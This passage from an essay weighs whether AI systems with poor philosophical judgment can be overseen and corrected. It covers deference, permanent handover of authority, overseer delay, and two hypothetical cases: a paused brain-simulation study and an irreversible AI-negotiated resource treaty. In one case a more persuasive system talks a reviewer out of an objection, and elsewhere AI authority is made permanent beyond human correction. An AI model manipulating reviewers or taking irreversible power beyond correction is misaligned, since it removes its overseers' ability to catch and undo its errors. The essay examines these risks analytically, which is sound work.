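Christiano's view is more convincing if people make the important decisions, but it isn't clear that they will, and not everyone thinks they should. In an interview for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, whereas Carlsmith wants AI that follows people's instructions. The interview also covered ways this could happen, from elected AI representatives to a gradual loss of human influence that nobody formally approves.

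People could also formally keep the final say without making the decisions. A participant in the discussion of Nardo's note imagined an AI system reaching a philosophical conclusion through arguments that even the smartest people can't follow. The participant thought that if other AI systems agreed, people would have no choice but to go along. An official would still sign off, but wouldn't catch a mistake that all the systems shared.

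It also matters who oversees the AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Dai that the approach most likely to work was AI that accepts correction from overseers who care about getting philosophy right. Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so their systems may have to satisfy users who don't care about philosophy. Dai added that if the companies controlled the systems instead, a few people would hold tremendous power, which could corrupt them. Shah agreed that this concentration of power was a real problem, but hoped good governance would stop individual users from seriously harming everyone else.

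Careful overseers need time to think. Dai pointed out that in a fast-moving world, a system might have to ask them about many things, and that the questions could change their values. Shah suggested that the system could hold back any question that might have this effect until it had helped people understand the problem better. That is sensible when decisions can wait, but they can't in the fast-moving world Dai describes.

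Delay may be a bigger problem than the number of questions. If 10,000 copies of a system each asked one question a day, and each answer took ten minutes, about 210 people working eight-hour days could answer them all. A large developer could afford to hire them, but their answers would come too late for a negotiation that ends in thirty seconds.

### Whether people can undo it, and whether the system knows its limits

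Carlsmith thinks a philosophical mistake threatens humanity's whole future only if it leads people permanently down the wrong path. In Forethought's interview, Bentham's Bulldog and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people who hand major decisions to AI should be able to take them back, or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Making the handover permanent would protect people from their own later foolishness if the AI was wiser than they were, but would stop them from correcting its mistakes if it was a poor philosopher. People therefore need good evidence of a system's philosophical competence before they make its authority permanent, and the tests available so far can't provide it.

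A system that knows it is bad at philosophy can avoid some of the danger. Suppose the system in the toy calculation could identify its doubtful decisions and postpone enough of them to remove four fifths of its errors. The risk of error per decision would fall from 10% to 2%, and the chance of making no errors would rise from 35% to 82%, even if the system got no better at philosophy. This works only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the older and smaller models researchers have tested were often overconfident.

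A comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, apparently by Dai, applies the same idea to the whole world. The commenter had thought it would be too late to stop once AI was better than people at most things but still poor at philosophy, but then saw a narrow way out, in which AI systems realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what this means for strategy. They would probably lack this understanding by default too, but it might be easier to instil than philosophical competence. One risk is that a system with a better grasp of strategy could also be better at getting its way. Someone else suggested reducing that risk by building tools that improve the strategic thinking of groups of people.

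### The same mistake in two settings

Suppose an AI system wrongly believes that digital minds can't suffer. A laboratory uses it to study dementia by simulating human brains in detail. Scientists approve each simulation a week in advance and can stop it at any time. The system mentions in its plan that it assumes the simulated brains feel nothing and that it can't defend this assumption. A reviewer objects, and the laboratory pauses the work.

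The system's poor philosophy does limited harm here. Some simulated brains may already have suffered, which nobody can undo, but the practice stops. A better philosopher would have avoided the mistake, but a more persuasive system with the same belief would have been worse, because it might have talked the reviewer out of the objection. If developers couldn't tell whether their training would produce the better philosopher or the more persuasive system, they would have a good reason to keep the poor philosopher.

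Suppose several governments use AI systems to negotiate how to divide the resources of the solar system. The systems reach an agreement within an hour, and machines that nobody can later reprogram will enforce it. The agreement treats all digital minds as property. The systems all treat it as certain that such minds can't suffer, so none of them raises the issue. Each system follows its instructions perfectly, because its government told it only to get the best deal.

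Neither the systems' obedience nor their engineering skill gives any protection in this case, and the skill makes the agreement easier to enforce. Even a little more doubt could have been very valuable. It would have helped most if the governments had told the systems in advance to choose the option easiest to undo whenever they were unsure, since an hour is too short for a proper debate about consciousness.

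The second case would be much more like the first if the agreement expired after ten years unless the governments renewed it. They would then have time to hear objections and correct the mistake, even if the systems had negotiated just as quickly and confidently. Slowing the negotiation to a month would help less if nobody involved thought to ask about digital minds. In the laboratory, letting the system approve its own simulations would make the mistake last longer, but people could still stop it once someone noticed.
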